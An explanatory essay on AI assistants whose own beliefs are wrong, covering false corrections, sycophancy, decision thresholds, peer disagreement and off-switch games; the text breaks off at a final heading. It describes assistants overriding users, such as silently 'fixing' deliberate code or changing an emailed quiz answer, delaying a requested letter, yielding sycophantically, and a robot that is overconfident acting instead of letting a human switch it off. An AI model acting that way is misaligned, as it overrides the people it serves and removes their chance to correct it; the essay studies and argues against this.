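# When the AI assistant, not the user, holds the false belief

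## How an assistant comes to be wrong when the user is right

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, edit text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks for the people who use them. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce plausible new text. People often hold false beliefs, and a useful assistant will point some of them out. But sometimes the false belief is the assistant's. It may then talk a person out of something true, or do the wrong thing on that person's behalf. ("Belief" here means only what a model's answers and actions treat as true. Nothing about an inner life hangs on the word.)

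In an invented example based on a real football transfer, a user writing a pub quiz in August 2026 mentions that Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid. The assistant's training data ends in February, before Silva left Manchester City, so it replies that the question contains a small mistake and that Silva plays for Manchester City. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collects 225 facts that changed after the models it studies were trained, and one of its prompts asks whether it is accurate that Silva plays for Real Madrid. An assistant that answers no has made a *false correction*, meaning that it has told a user that a true statement of theirs is false. This does little damage in a pub quiz, but it could do more with the collection's 62 facts from revised American drug labels.

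### Four cases

On a question of fact the user may be right or wrong, and so may the assistant, which gives four cases.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | Nothing to correct | False correction |
| **User wrong** | Sycophancy | A falsehood goes uncorrected, or another replaces it |

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user, or dropping a correct answer, when the user has given no reason to. It is the characteristic error when the assistant knows the right answer but gives in to the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes echoing a false claim from agreeing with a true one, and uses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, to avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy. When the user and the assistant are both wrong, they may share the same false belief, and the assistant's agreement makes the user more confident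 in it. They may also hold different false beliefs, and the assistant replaces the user's with its own. The user is then still wrong, but this is not a false correction, because the user's original statement was false.

Two of these cases look the same to the assistant. Whether the user or the assistant is wrong about Silva, their answers differ, and the assistant's own answer fits everything it has learned. A rule such as "correct users when they are wrong" does not help, because an assistant with a false belief will use it to correct users who are right.

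Sycophancy gives the user's word too much weight, and false correction gives it too little. *BASIL* (2025) describes this contrast in terms of probability, comparing a model's belief with the one a rational reasoner would reach from the same evidence. A model over-updates when it goes past that belief and under-updates when it stops short. Suppose the quiz writer's remark that Silva has moved should raise the assistant's confidence in the move from 5% to 60%, since people rarely invent transfers. An assistant that goes to 99% has over-updated, while one that goes only to 6% has under-updated and will probably issue the correction.

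So a remedy for one error can make the other worse. A developer who is tired of flattery might instruct the assistant to hold its ground when users disagree. It would then stand firm against the user who thinks the Earth is flat, but also against the quiz writer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to a user's false claim is more a failure of the general process by which a model revises its answers in light of new information in the conversation than a form of approval-seeking. If that is right, reducing deference could also reduce useful revision. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) calls this danger over-correction and tests for it by taking questions the model has got wrong, having a simulated user tentatively suggest the right answer, and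 counting how often the model accepts it.

A model's tone can also get worse. *FIGS* (2026) describes a "paternalism trap", in which a model stops yielding to users but becomes cold and dismissive. The model still improves on a score that counts only sycophancy.

An assistant can give in when it should hold firm, or hold firm when it should give in. Getting it to weigh reasons, or to look the transfer up, can reduce both errors, whereas making it yield more or less readily across the board exchanges one for the other. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. By that standard, an assistant that drops Manchester City merely because the user repeats the claim more loudly is right only by luck, and it will also give in to the next user who insists just as loudly on Barcelona.

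### Where the mistake comes from

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model produces as if it were known fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student who guesses at a hard exam question, and argues that training and testing reward guessing over admitting doubt. Suppose a user mentions that her grandfather's village never had a railway station. The model's training text covers thousands of villages with stations and may never mention this one. The model may reply that the station opened in 1894, as fluently as it would state something true. The invented date makes the false correction more persuasive than a bare denial, because it suggests that someone checked.

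The Silva error has a different origin, because he did play for Manchester City. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, where the answer was once true, from confabulation, where the model made it up. Ordinary usage often doesn't separate the two. For example, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, a support page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses "hallucination" for both confusion about current events and baseless quotations. But the difference matters when checking an answer. A search will probably expose the invented station because nothing supports it, while a careless search about Silva may turn up more of the years of match reports that place him at his old club.

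Stale knowledge arises because every model has a *training cutoff*, the date after which nothing entered its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 and warns that models may not know of anything later. A model's knowledge can also be less reliable for the months just before its cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and for one model it is August 2025, five months before the training data ends. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built around Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map, similarly suggests that some answers follow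 the old map because there is so much more text about it.

A model cannot reliably report where its knowledge stops. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that models may name a cutoff that is too early and still hallucinate about events well after their real one. It also notes that a model can base health advice on guidance that has since changed, with no sign of doubt. Nothing marks a fact as outdated, so the model treats "Silva plays for Manchester City" the same way as "Manchester is in England", though the first is far more likely to go out of date.

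Many assistants can now search the web, so the training cutoff alone cannot explain an outdated answer, as the Columbia Journalism Review has observed. The assistant must also have skipped the search or used the results poorly. An assistant that does not doubt its outdated information has little reason to search.

An assistant can hold a wrong belief without wrongly correcting the user. It could have written that its latest information has Silva at Manchester City, but that he may have moved since. A stale fact leads to a flat denial only when the assistant's confidence exceeds its accuracy. *Calibration* is the match between the two, so claims held with 90% confidence should be true nine times in ten. If only seven in ten are true, the assistant is overconfident, and some of its confident corrections will be false.

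OpenAI lists overconfident answers among ChatGPT's known limits. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks confident wrong answers as the worst kind and hedged wrong answers as the second worst. Good calibration would help an assistant word its answers and decide when to look something up, but would not eliminate its false beliefs. A perfectly calibrated assistant is wrong about one in ten of the things it believes with 90% confidence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a mathematical argument that, for certain classes of facts, calibrated models must hallucinate at some minimum rate.

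An assistant can also be wrong because someone has told it something false. Before a conversation starts, the company that runs the assistant usually gives it a block of instructions, called the system prompt, which often includes facts such as today's date. *ViAdminShift* suggests that the model may treat a date given there as the present. If a forgotten template says February when it is August, the assistant may treat a summer transfer as something that has not happened yet, even if its other information is good. These errors are not limited to dates. In security tests that went wrong in 2026, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it had access. Users are badly placed to catch such errors because they cannot see the system prompt and, as OpenAI acknowledges, may not know it exists.

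### Saying it, acting on it, overriding the user

When the assistant states its correction, the user can at least see the disagreement. The quiz writer reads that Silva plays for Manchester City, so she knows what the assistant believes and can check the claim or ignore it. She may still defer to the assistant, which is a real harm.

A user has much less chance to correct an assistant's false belief if the assistant acts on it without telling her. A programming example in the *Model Spec* shows how easily this could happen. A user asks for type labels (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) in a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search from zero, so it returns zero for a list of positive numbers, which looks like a bug. In a chat, OpenAI wants the assistant to add the labels, leave the zero unchanged and mention the possible bug. If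 the code goes straight into another program with no room for comment, the assistant should still leave the zero unchanged, and fixing it silently counts as a violation.

Now suppose the zero was deliberate. The numbers are daily profits, and the function reports the worst loss, or zero if no day made a loss. A remark about the supposed bug would take the programmer ten seconds to dismiss, but if the assistant silently "fixes" it, the program will be wrong only in months without losses, when it will report the smallest profit as a loss. The programmer wrote that line correctly and has no particular reason to read it again.

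An *override* goes further. The assistant acts against the user's instruction, or without waiting for it, because it judges that it knows better. Say the user tells it to email a quiz to two thousand subscribers with Real Madrid as the answer, and it changes the answer to Manchester City before sending. The user may not find out until subscribers complain, when it is too late to recall the email. OpenAI counts sent emails, deleted files and purchases among the side effects that call for care, and asks its models to prefer easily reversible steps. It also tells them to stay within the limits agreed with the user, even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. This strictness is sensible because overstepping will seem justified to an assistant whether it is right or mistaken.

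The *Model Spec* allows a model not to follow instructions it suspects are mistaken, though it should ask the user before doing anything potentially costly. Asking protects a user who was right, because otherwise the assistant's false belief would be enough to override a good instruction. OpenAI has since revised the document, and according to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". During a conversation, the assistant is still usually the one who has to judge whether a premise is false.

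Delay can also become a way of overriding the user. In one exchange that the 2025 version approves of, a user wants a resignation letter for the next day. The assistant pauses before drafting it because the user earlier named saving for a home as a top priority. A good friend might do the same, but if the user has since bought the home, the assistant is delaying the letter because of outdated information, as with Silva's old club.

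### Why a goal is never read off directly

In the resignation case, the assistant relied on an *inferred goal*, which is what it concludes the user wants, based on the user's words and actions and its own beliefs about the world. Those beliefs always affect the inference, because inferring a goal from an action requires assuming what the action would achieve, and that assumption depends on the observer's understanding of the situation. If a man reaches for the red box, where his cup is, but a household robot's records wrongly list the cup as being in the blue box, the robot will conclude that he has lost track of the cup and hand him the blue box.

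*Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) describes a system that reasons in much this way. To choose which object a helper should hand to someone, the system first infers whether that person has a false belief about where things are. It picks the object the person seems to be going for if they don't, and another suitable object nearby if they do. This is reasonable as long as the system's own record of the objects is correct. *Who is Mistaken?* (2016), which trains models to spot mistaken characters in drawn scenes, makes the same assumption in its opening example, where the viewer sees the whole scene and the character does not. In practice, an assistant's record may be wrong, and then the assistant can't tell a man who goes straight to the box with his cup in it from one who has forgotten where he put it.

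## Theory: how sure an assistant should be before it contradicts someone

An assistant that cannot tell whether it or the user is mistaken can still estimate how likely each possibility is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, provides a rule for using these estimates to decide when to speak up.

### What a correction costs when it is wrong

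Suppose that exactly one of the two is right, and let p be the chance that it is the assistant. Let B be the benefit of a true correction and C the harm of a false one, both compared with saying nothing. An assistant that corrects the user can expect to gain pB − (1 − p)C, while one that says nothing gains zero. Correcting is therefore worthwhile when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

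p > C / (B + C)

If a false correction does four times as much harm as a true one does good, then B = 1 and C = 4, and the assistant should be more than 80% sure before it corrects anyone. An assistant that corrects a user whenever it thinks it is more likely right than wrong is in effect treating B and C as equal. B already includes the harm of leaving a mistaken user uncorrected, so that harm doesn't need a separate term.

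Doctors have a version of this rule, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* describes how a doctor compares four outcomes (a patient with or without the disease, treated or untreated) to find the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. That probability varies widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

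Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same reasoning to software. His program LookOut read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting, and opened her calendar if the probability was high enough. The threshold rose when she was deep in another task, because an unwanted calendar would do more harm, and fell when she was in a hurry, because missing a wanted one would do more harm.

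Exam marking can build in the same rule. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, as in the example above. They want the threshold stated in the instructions because the right level of caution depends on the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to follow such an instruction, and notes that an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

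C is higher when an action cannot be undone, and so is the threshold. Telling the quiz writer that Silva plays for Manchester City might justify C = 4. Changing the answer in an email to two thousand subscribers might justify C = 99, which puts the threshold at 99%. The threshold approaches 100% as C grows but never reaches it, so the rule permits any action if the assistant is confident enough. It therefore offers little protection against an overconfident assistant, and a flat prohibition on the worst irreversible actions may be safer than a calculation.

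### Checking and asking

The assistant often has options besides correcting the user or keeping quiet. Suppose it can look up the answer, the lookup is always right, and the delay lowers the payoff by c = 0.1. It then corrects the user only when the user is wrong, so its expected gain is pB − c. Looking up the answer is better than silence when p is above c/B, and better than correcting the user immediately when p is below 1 − c/C. The table gives three invented cases.

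| | B | C | Threshold if it cannot check | Check first if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about Silva in a chat | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 and 0.975 |
| Changed answer in a mass email | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.10 and 0.999 |
| Warning that a drug dose looks too high | 100 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.001 and 0.996 |

In all three, a cheap and reliable check is the best choice across most of the range.

The *value of information* of a check is the improvement in the outcome that the assistant can expect from learning the answer, before subtracting the effort of checking. For an assistant that would otherwise correct the user about Silva, this is the chance that it is wrong times the harm it would do. At 95% confidence, that is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which is enough to justify the lookup. At 99.9%, it is 0.004, and the lookup no longer seems worthwhile. Overconfidence therefore makes the assistant more willing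 to correct people and less willing to check first.

The less accurate a check is, the narrower the range of confidence in which it is worth making. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does. This counts against asking a user "Are you sure?", because a mistaken user will say yes about as readily as one who is right. "When did he move?" is a better question, because someone who has read about the transfer can probably answer it.

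LookOut already had a third option, asking the user, for probabilities too low to justify acting but too high to ignore. Recent systems use language models to do the calculation. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent considers the possible answers to a question, works out how each would change its best action, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden on the user. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a fixed level, regardless of the stakes.

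*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user will correct the assistant after it acts. If corrections take the user little effort, the paper's system often calculates that asking first is no better than acting now and being corrected later. On household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a system trained to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that system. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and asked for fewer clarifications the more they reasoned.

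The users in those experiments were themselves language models, prompted to accept or correct each answer based on what they actually wanted. Real users have to notice the mistake first. If the assistant removes the programmer's deliberate zero as a bug fix without telling her, she cannot correct it, however easy the correction would be. Both systems are also designed to handle uncertainty about what the user wants, and they rely on the assistant's own estimate of that uncertainty. An assistant that is almost certain it understands the situation will see little value in asking any question.

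### The user's word as evidence

The p in the cost rule must be the assistant's confidence *after* accounting for what the user said. The quiz writer's remark is evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how much it should change the assistant's confidence.

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a player is still at his old club, and that this confidence is accurate. Suppose also that users say he has joined the new club 90% of the time if he has, and 2% of the time if he hasn't. In 10,000 such conversations, the player has moved in 500, and 450 of those users say so. He hasn't moved in the other 9,500, and 190 of those users wrongly say he has. So 640 users report a move, and 450 of them, about 70%, are right. The assistant's initial confidence was above the 80% threshold, but after taking the user's remark into account, it should be only about 30% sure of the old club and should not correct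 the user.

Now suppose the assistant had been 99.9% sure. It would expect the player to have moved in only 10 of the 10,000 conversations. In 9 of those the user says so, but about 200 users in the other conversations report a move that never happened. So when a user reports a move, the assistant puts the chance that she is right at about 4%, and corrects her.

The user said the same thing both times, and her remark is 45 times more likely if the player has moved. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so her remark should leave the assistant only about 30% sure of its belief. Confidence of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, so the assistant would still be about 96% sure. If 95% was the accurate figure, being overconfident by less than five percentage points has made the assistant discount nearly all of the user's evidence. To remain 80% sure after hearing her, it would have to start at about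 99.4%.

How much weight a user deserves depends on how often people say such a thing when it is false. On a subject full of popular myths, that might be 40% of the time instead of 2%, and the same assistant, starting out 95% sure of its own belief, should then give the user only about an 11% chance of being right.

### How philosophers think about disagreement

The calculation does not show where the 2% comes from. If the assistant judges users by how often they disagree with it, it assumes that it is right, which is the point in dispute. Philosophers have argued at length, mostly using simple examples, about what someone in this position may assume.

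Two friends are splitting a restaurant bill equally, and each works out the share in their head. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. When they have disagreed before, each has been right about equally often, and neither is tired or drunk tonight. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that each should now treat the two answers as roughly equally likely, because the disagreement is as much evidence of their own mistake as of their friend's.

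Elga (2007) defends this position, which he calls the *equal weight view*, in *Reflection and Disagreement*. If two equally good judges of horse races often disagreed about the winner, and one of them were entitled to be 70% sure of herself in each dispute, she could eventually conclude that she was the better judge without ever looking up a result. Elga thinks this absurd, but an assistant could easily make the same mistake by counting each outdated fact in its memory as another user's error. If its estimate of how often users report false transfers gradually rose from 2% to 20%, the quiz writer's chance of being right would fall from 70% to 19%.

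Elga's rule is that when you discover a disagreement, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand, had you known the circumstances but not yet reasoned about the disputed question. Suppose an assistant and a user disagree about which club a footballer plays for, six months after the assistant's training cutoff. Under Elga's rule, the assistant's confidence should depend on how often it turns out to be right in such disagreements, not on the match reports it remembers.

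The rule does not always mean meeting in the middle. If the friend says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, you should not split the difference. Elga explains that you would have said beforehand that an answer that seemed insane to you was probably the friend's mistake. But high confidence alone does not justify standing firm, as another of Christensen's examples shows. You add up the numbers on a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery and find that it has lost. She adds them up and says it has won. You were 99.9999% sure, but your confidence should drop a long way, because it came mostly from the odds of the lottery, which she knows as well as you do, and you differ only in your mental arithmetic.

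Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal weight view gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20% confidence in some claim. One person reads it correctly and is 20% confident, while the other misreads it and is 80% confident. If both move to 50%, their new confidence depends only on their opinions about the evidence. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, the original evidence and the opinions both count, so the person who read the evidence correctly should move less, but she should still move. Similarly, a mathematician with a valid proof ought to lose some confidence when every colleague who examines it declares it unsound, because she can't be certain that the mistake is theirs.

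Christensen answers in a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, that moving towards the other person is the right response to the disagreement itself, which is one piece of evidence, but does not make up for having misread the rest. He also states a principle, Independence, that he thinks divides the two camps: when I decide how much weight another person's opinion deserves, I should set aside the reasoning that led me to my own. Under this principle, the assistant may not argue that the user is unreliable about Silva because Silva plays for Manchester City, but it may argue that its information ends in February, that players change clubs in the summer, and that the user is writing in August.

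Independence sometimes allows you to stand firm. In another version of the restaurant story, you work out the bill on paper, check it, and repeat it several times on a reliable calculator, getting $43. Your friend says she did the same and got $45. Christensen agrees that you may stick to $43. Two people who had both been that careful would almost never disagree, so something odd has happened, and you can rule out more of the possible explanations for yourself than for her. For instance, you know that you aren't joking and that you were paying attention.

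An assistant can't easily use this argument about anything it merely remembers. It is more like the people in another of Christensen's examples, who take a trial drug that ruins their algebra but leaves them feeling as clear-headed as ever. An assistant that hallucinates a date likewise gets no warning that it is wrong. If the assistant has just run the user's code or done the sum with a calculator, it is in a much better position to use the argument, and it can show the user the result.

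The disagreement between Kelly and the equal weight view probably matters less for assistants than for philosophers. Both views mainly concern people who share the same evidence, and in the Silva case the user has evidence that the assistant lacks, so neither gives the assistant a reason to hold firm there. The views do differ when user and assistant look at the same ten lines of code. Kelly would let whoever has read the code correctly change their belief less. This is plausible as a judgment made afterwards but hard to use as advice, since a careless reader can be just as sure. Independence is more practical because the assistant can follow it without first knowing who is right.

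None of this is settled. *More hope for conciliationism* reports that the view that one should move substantially towards a peer's opinion has received largely negative attention since those early papers. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal weight view undermines itself, because many able philosophers reject it and so, by its own standard, its supporters should believe it less. Christensen accepts something like this about his own position, telling the interview site 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in it than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists agreed, though he suspects he is still a bit more confident than it permits.

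### Are a user and an assistant peers?

Kelly (2006) calls people epistemic peers on a question if they are equal in general virtues, such as intelligence and thoroughness, and have had equal exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. A user and an assistant will rarely meet the second condition, and which of them has had more exposure changes with the subject, sometimes within a single message.

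The user nearly always knows more than the assistant about her own life and surroundings. Christensen gives the example of a friend who thinks you may have had cereal for breakfast when you vividly remember bacon and eggs. You needn't change your mind, because you have evidence she lacks. The assistant is in the friend's position when the question is what a program is for, whether the user has bought the home she was saving for, or what today's date is. The assistant has usually read far more than the user about the boiling point of ethanol or French grammar. But a nurse who asks about her own ward's procedures, or a woman who asks about her grandfather's village, may well know more about them than the assistant could have learned from its training data.

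Elga explains how to use advice from someone who reasons well but lacks a fact. Suppose your weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, not knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. Elga's view is that you should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. A user can treat an assistant the same way by telling it about the transfer and asking what follows for the rest of her quiz. The assistant can cooperate by reasoning from what she tells it instead of disputing it.

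Counting the sources that disagree with a user can mislead an assistant. Elga says that if 99 equally good judges independently disagree with you, their verdict should far outweigh yours. But reports from before the summer that place Silva at Manchester City can't show whether he moved that summer, even if an assistant has read thousands of them and they look like an overwhelming majority against one user.

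Elga's defence of the equal weight view could also mislead an assistant whose information is out of date. Critics object that the view would force people to suspend judgment on everything their clever friends dispute. Elga replies that in politics and ethics we seldom regard our opponents as peers, because they also disagree with us about many related questions. Someone who thinks a friend is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of the dying won't expect that friend to be right about abortion. A user who has followed the football all summer may disagree with the assistant about the manager, the new signings and the league table as well as about Silva. The assistant would think she was wrong every time, and on Elga's reasoning it should trust her judgment less and its own more. But they disagree on all these points because its information is older than hers. So when the assistant judges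 how reliable she is, it has to set aside both its belief about Silva and everything else it learned before the same cutoff that may since have changed.

### Learning when to defer

A program can learn from past cases when to leave a decision to someone else, instead of working this out during a conversation. In the 1950s C. K. Chow gave machines that read printed characters the option of rejecting a character instead of guessing. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than d. This *reject option* depends only on the machine's own confidence, not on whether the person who handles the rejects will do any better.

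Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, in which a model can pass a case to an outside decision-maker and learns when to do so partly from how that decision-maker behaves, biases included. In their experiments, this improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the outside decision-maker was inconsistent or biased. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier that answers and a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should answer.

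In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the penalty for deferring in such systems can be the expert's errors alone, or those errors plus a penalty for consulting the expert. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, consulting the user adds 0.05, and users are wrong about recent transfers 10% of the time. The average penalty for deferring is then 0.15, so an assistant that is wrong about these transfers 30% of the time should defer, while one that is wrong 5% of the time should not. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) analyse a model in which the same two quantities, confidence in oneself and confidence in the human, determine whether a robot should let a person switch it off.

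Learning to defer could help with the Silva problem because the training examples include the right answers. A rejector can therefore learn that the model does badly on recent transfers even when its stated confidence is high. The method is still an imperfect fit for conversation. The standard set-up treats the expert as a fixed predictor, whereas an assistant talks to a different user each time and often has no information about them. Work such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is moving beyond a single expert. Someone also has to supply the right answers, and answers about recent events soon go out of date.

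### The case against too much humility

An assistant that applied all of this might never commit to anything. Elga calls the corresponding worry about his own view "spinelessness". If an assistant attaches a warning to every answer, users can't use the warnings to decide which answers to check.

But the cost rule doesn't require the assistant to hedge everywhere. When a user says the Earth is flat, the assistant stays almost as sure that it's round, and it should say so plainly. When it is unsure, it can often make a narrower claim that it is sure of. For example, when LookOut couldn't work out which day an email meant, it showed the whole week in the calendar instead of guessing a day. "He was at Manchester City in February" is a narrower claim than "He plays for Manchester City", but it is still specific.

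Deference also leaves false beliefs uncorrected. With the threshold at 80%, an assistant that is 79% sure a user is wrong says nothing, although 79 out of 100 such users are wrong if its confidence is accurate. Those users keep their mistaken belief and may think the assistant agreed with it.

That is a drawback, but much of it comes from treating flat contradiction and silence as the only choices. An assistant can also word a doubt modestly, which it can do when it is less sure. Suppose that a remark about what it knew as of February brings most of the benefit of a correction, say 0.8, and does little harm to a user who was right, say 0.2, because it takes only a moment to read. The threshold for making the remark is then 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2), or 20%. The assistant that was only 30% sure of the old club after hearing from the quiz writer should not contradict her, but it should still mention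 its February information.

The most serious complaint concerns users who are harmed by their own mistakes. Someone who has misremembered the maximum dose of a painkiller does not benefit from an assistant that takes her word for it. The cost rule supports the critics here. With the table's invented figures, an assistant needs to be only 20% sure that she is wrong before it warns her, much as a doctor may treat malaria on a modest suspicion. If it can look up the current label first, it should do so almost regardless of how sure it is, since the label may have changed after its training cutoff. A warning also leaves the decision with her. Refusing to continue, or quietly changing the dose in her medication schedule, would do far more harm if she were right, so either would require more certainty.

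Part of the complaint is still valid, because somebody has to choose B and C, and a developer who chooses them for everyone will get them wrong for many people. A lawyer checking a court filing may want to hear every doubt the assistant has, while a novelist halfway through a chapter may want to hear none. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the thresholds themselves.

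## Theory: assistants that act on goals inferred from a wrong model

An assistant that books tickets, deletes files or sends email can either do what it thinks the user wants or show her the plan first, so that she can stop it. The right choice depends on how well it has understood her, and an assistant with a false belief about the world may be sure it has understood her when it hasn't. Most of the theory about this choice comes from small mathematical games between a human and a robot, where "robot" means any system that acts on someone's behalf.

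### The off-switch game

Several of these games build on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In it, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure how good a particular action would be. The robot can act at once without consulting her, announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

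If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the other two moves, because she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. For a robot that would otherwise act, the gain from waiting is the chance that the action is bad times the harm it would do. This gain is the value of the information her decision provides.

Suppose a robot believes its plan has a 0.9 chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 0.1 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting for the user to decide is worth 9 if she never errs, because she would stop the bad plan. If she errs 5% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 20, or about 8.5, so the robot should still wait.

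Now suppose the robot is wrongly certain that the plan is worth +10. It expects 10 from acting and only 9.5 from waiting, because it thinks that if the user stops the plan, she will be stopping a good one by mistake, so it overrides her. If the original odds were accurate, acting on plans like this one is actually worth 7 on average, and waiting is worth about 8.5.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Expected value of acting | Expected value of waiting |
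|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 97% | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.5 |

With these figures, the robot stops waiting once it is about 97.4% confident. A robot that is 99% sure when it should be only 90% sure will therefore act alone every time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve. In simplified notation:

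incentive to wait = σ²r − |μ|k

The robot's best estimate of the plan's value is μ, and the variance σ² measures how unsure it is. The parameter r measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the plan's true value, and k is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² shrinks to zero, the first term disappears, leaving only the loss the robot expects from being overruled. If the robot also thinks that she never errs, it expects her to agree, so k is zero and the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting.

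Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait for the human's decision only if the robot also treats that decision as evidence about what is good for her. If it treats her pressing the switch as a random event, waiting is never better than the best other move. An assistant that attributes every objection to user error reasons in much the same way.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer to the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. In the worked example, a robot that is rightly 90% sure should stop waiting if the user errs more than about 18% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the point that the case for deference weakens when the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident.

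Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may need an off switch, because if it lacks some "key datum" it may choose something that the human knows to be disastrous. The assistant that changes Silva's club in the quiz email is in this position. It knows that the quiz writer wants correct answers, but it is certain of a bad plan because it is wrong about the transfer. In the misconfigured security tests, Claude also lacked a key fact, because it did not know that the network was real.

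Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, written for one of the two systems, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is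 worth zero.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **User has the old system** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **User has the new system** | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which gives an average result of +1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average is +1.75. So even when the assistant and the user want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational, an assistant can do better by sometimes not asking.

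If the assistant's question also tells her which system the code is for, she can approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the average rises to +2. Garber and colleagues prove that when either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But more limited communication can make the best policy less deferential, and so can giving the human more information. In a variant of the example, the assistant should ask less often when the user knows her full version number instead of just the first digit. An assistant that asks less is therefore not necessarily overconfident.

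Everything that the two sides observe in this example is true. Suppose instead that the assistant sometimes mistakes new-system code for old-system code and runs it without asking. Its policy is still better than always asking "Shall I run it?" unless it makes this mistake with more than 60% of new-system code. If a crash is ten times as bad, at −50, the limit falls to 6%. The more harm a mistake does, the less often the assistant can make it before always asking becomes the better policy. Telling the user what the code is for would not fully protect her, because the assistant would tell her the wrong thing, but she would at least have a claim she could check.

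### Obedience and its price

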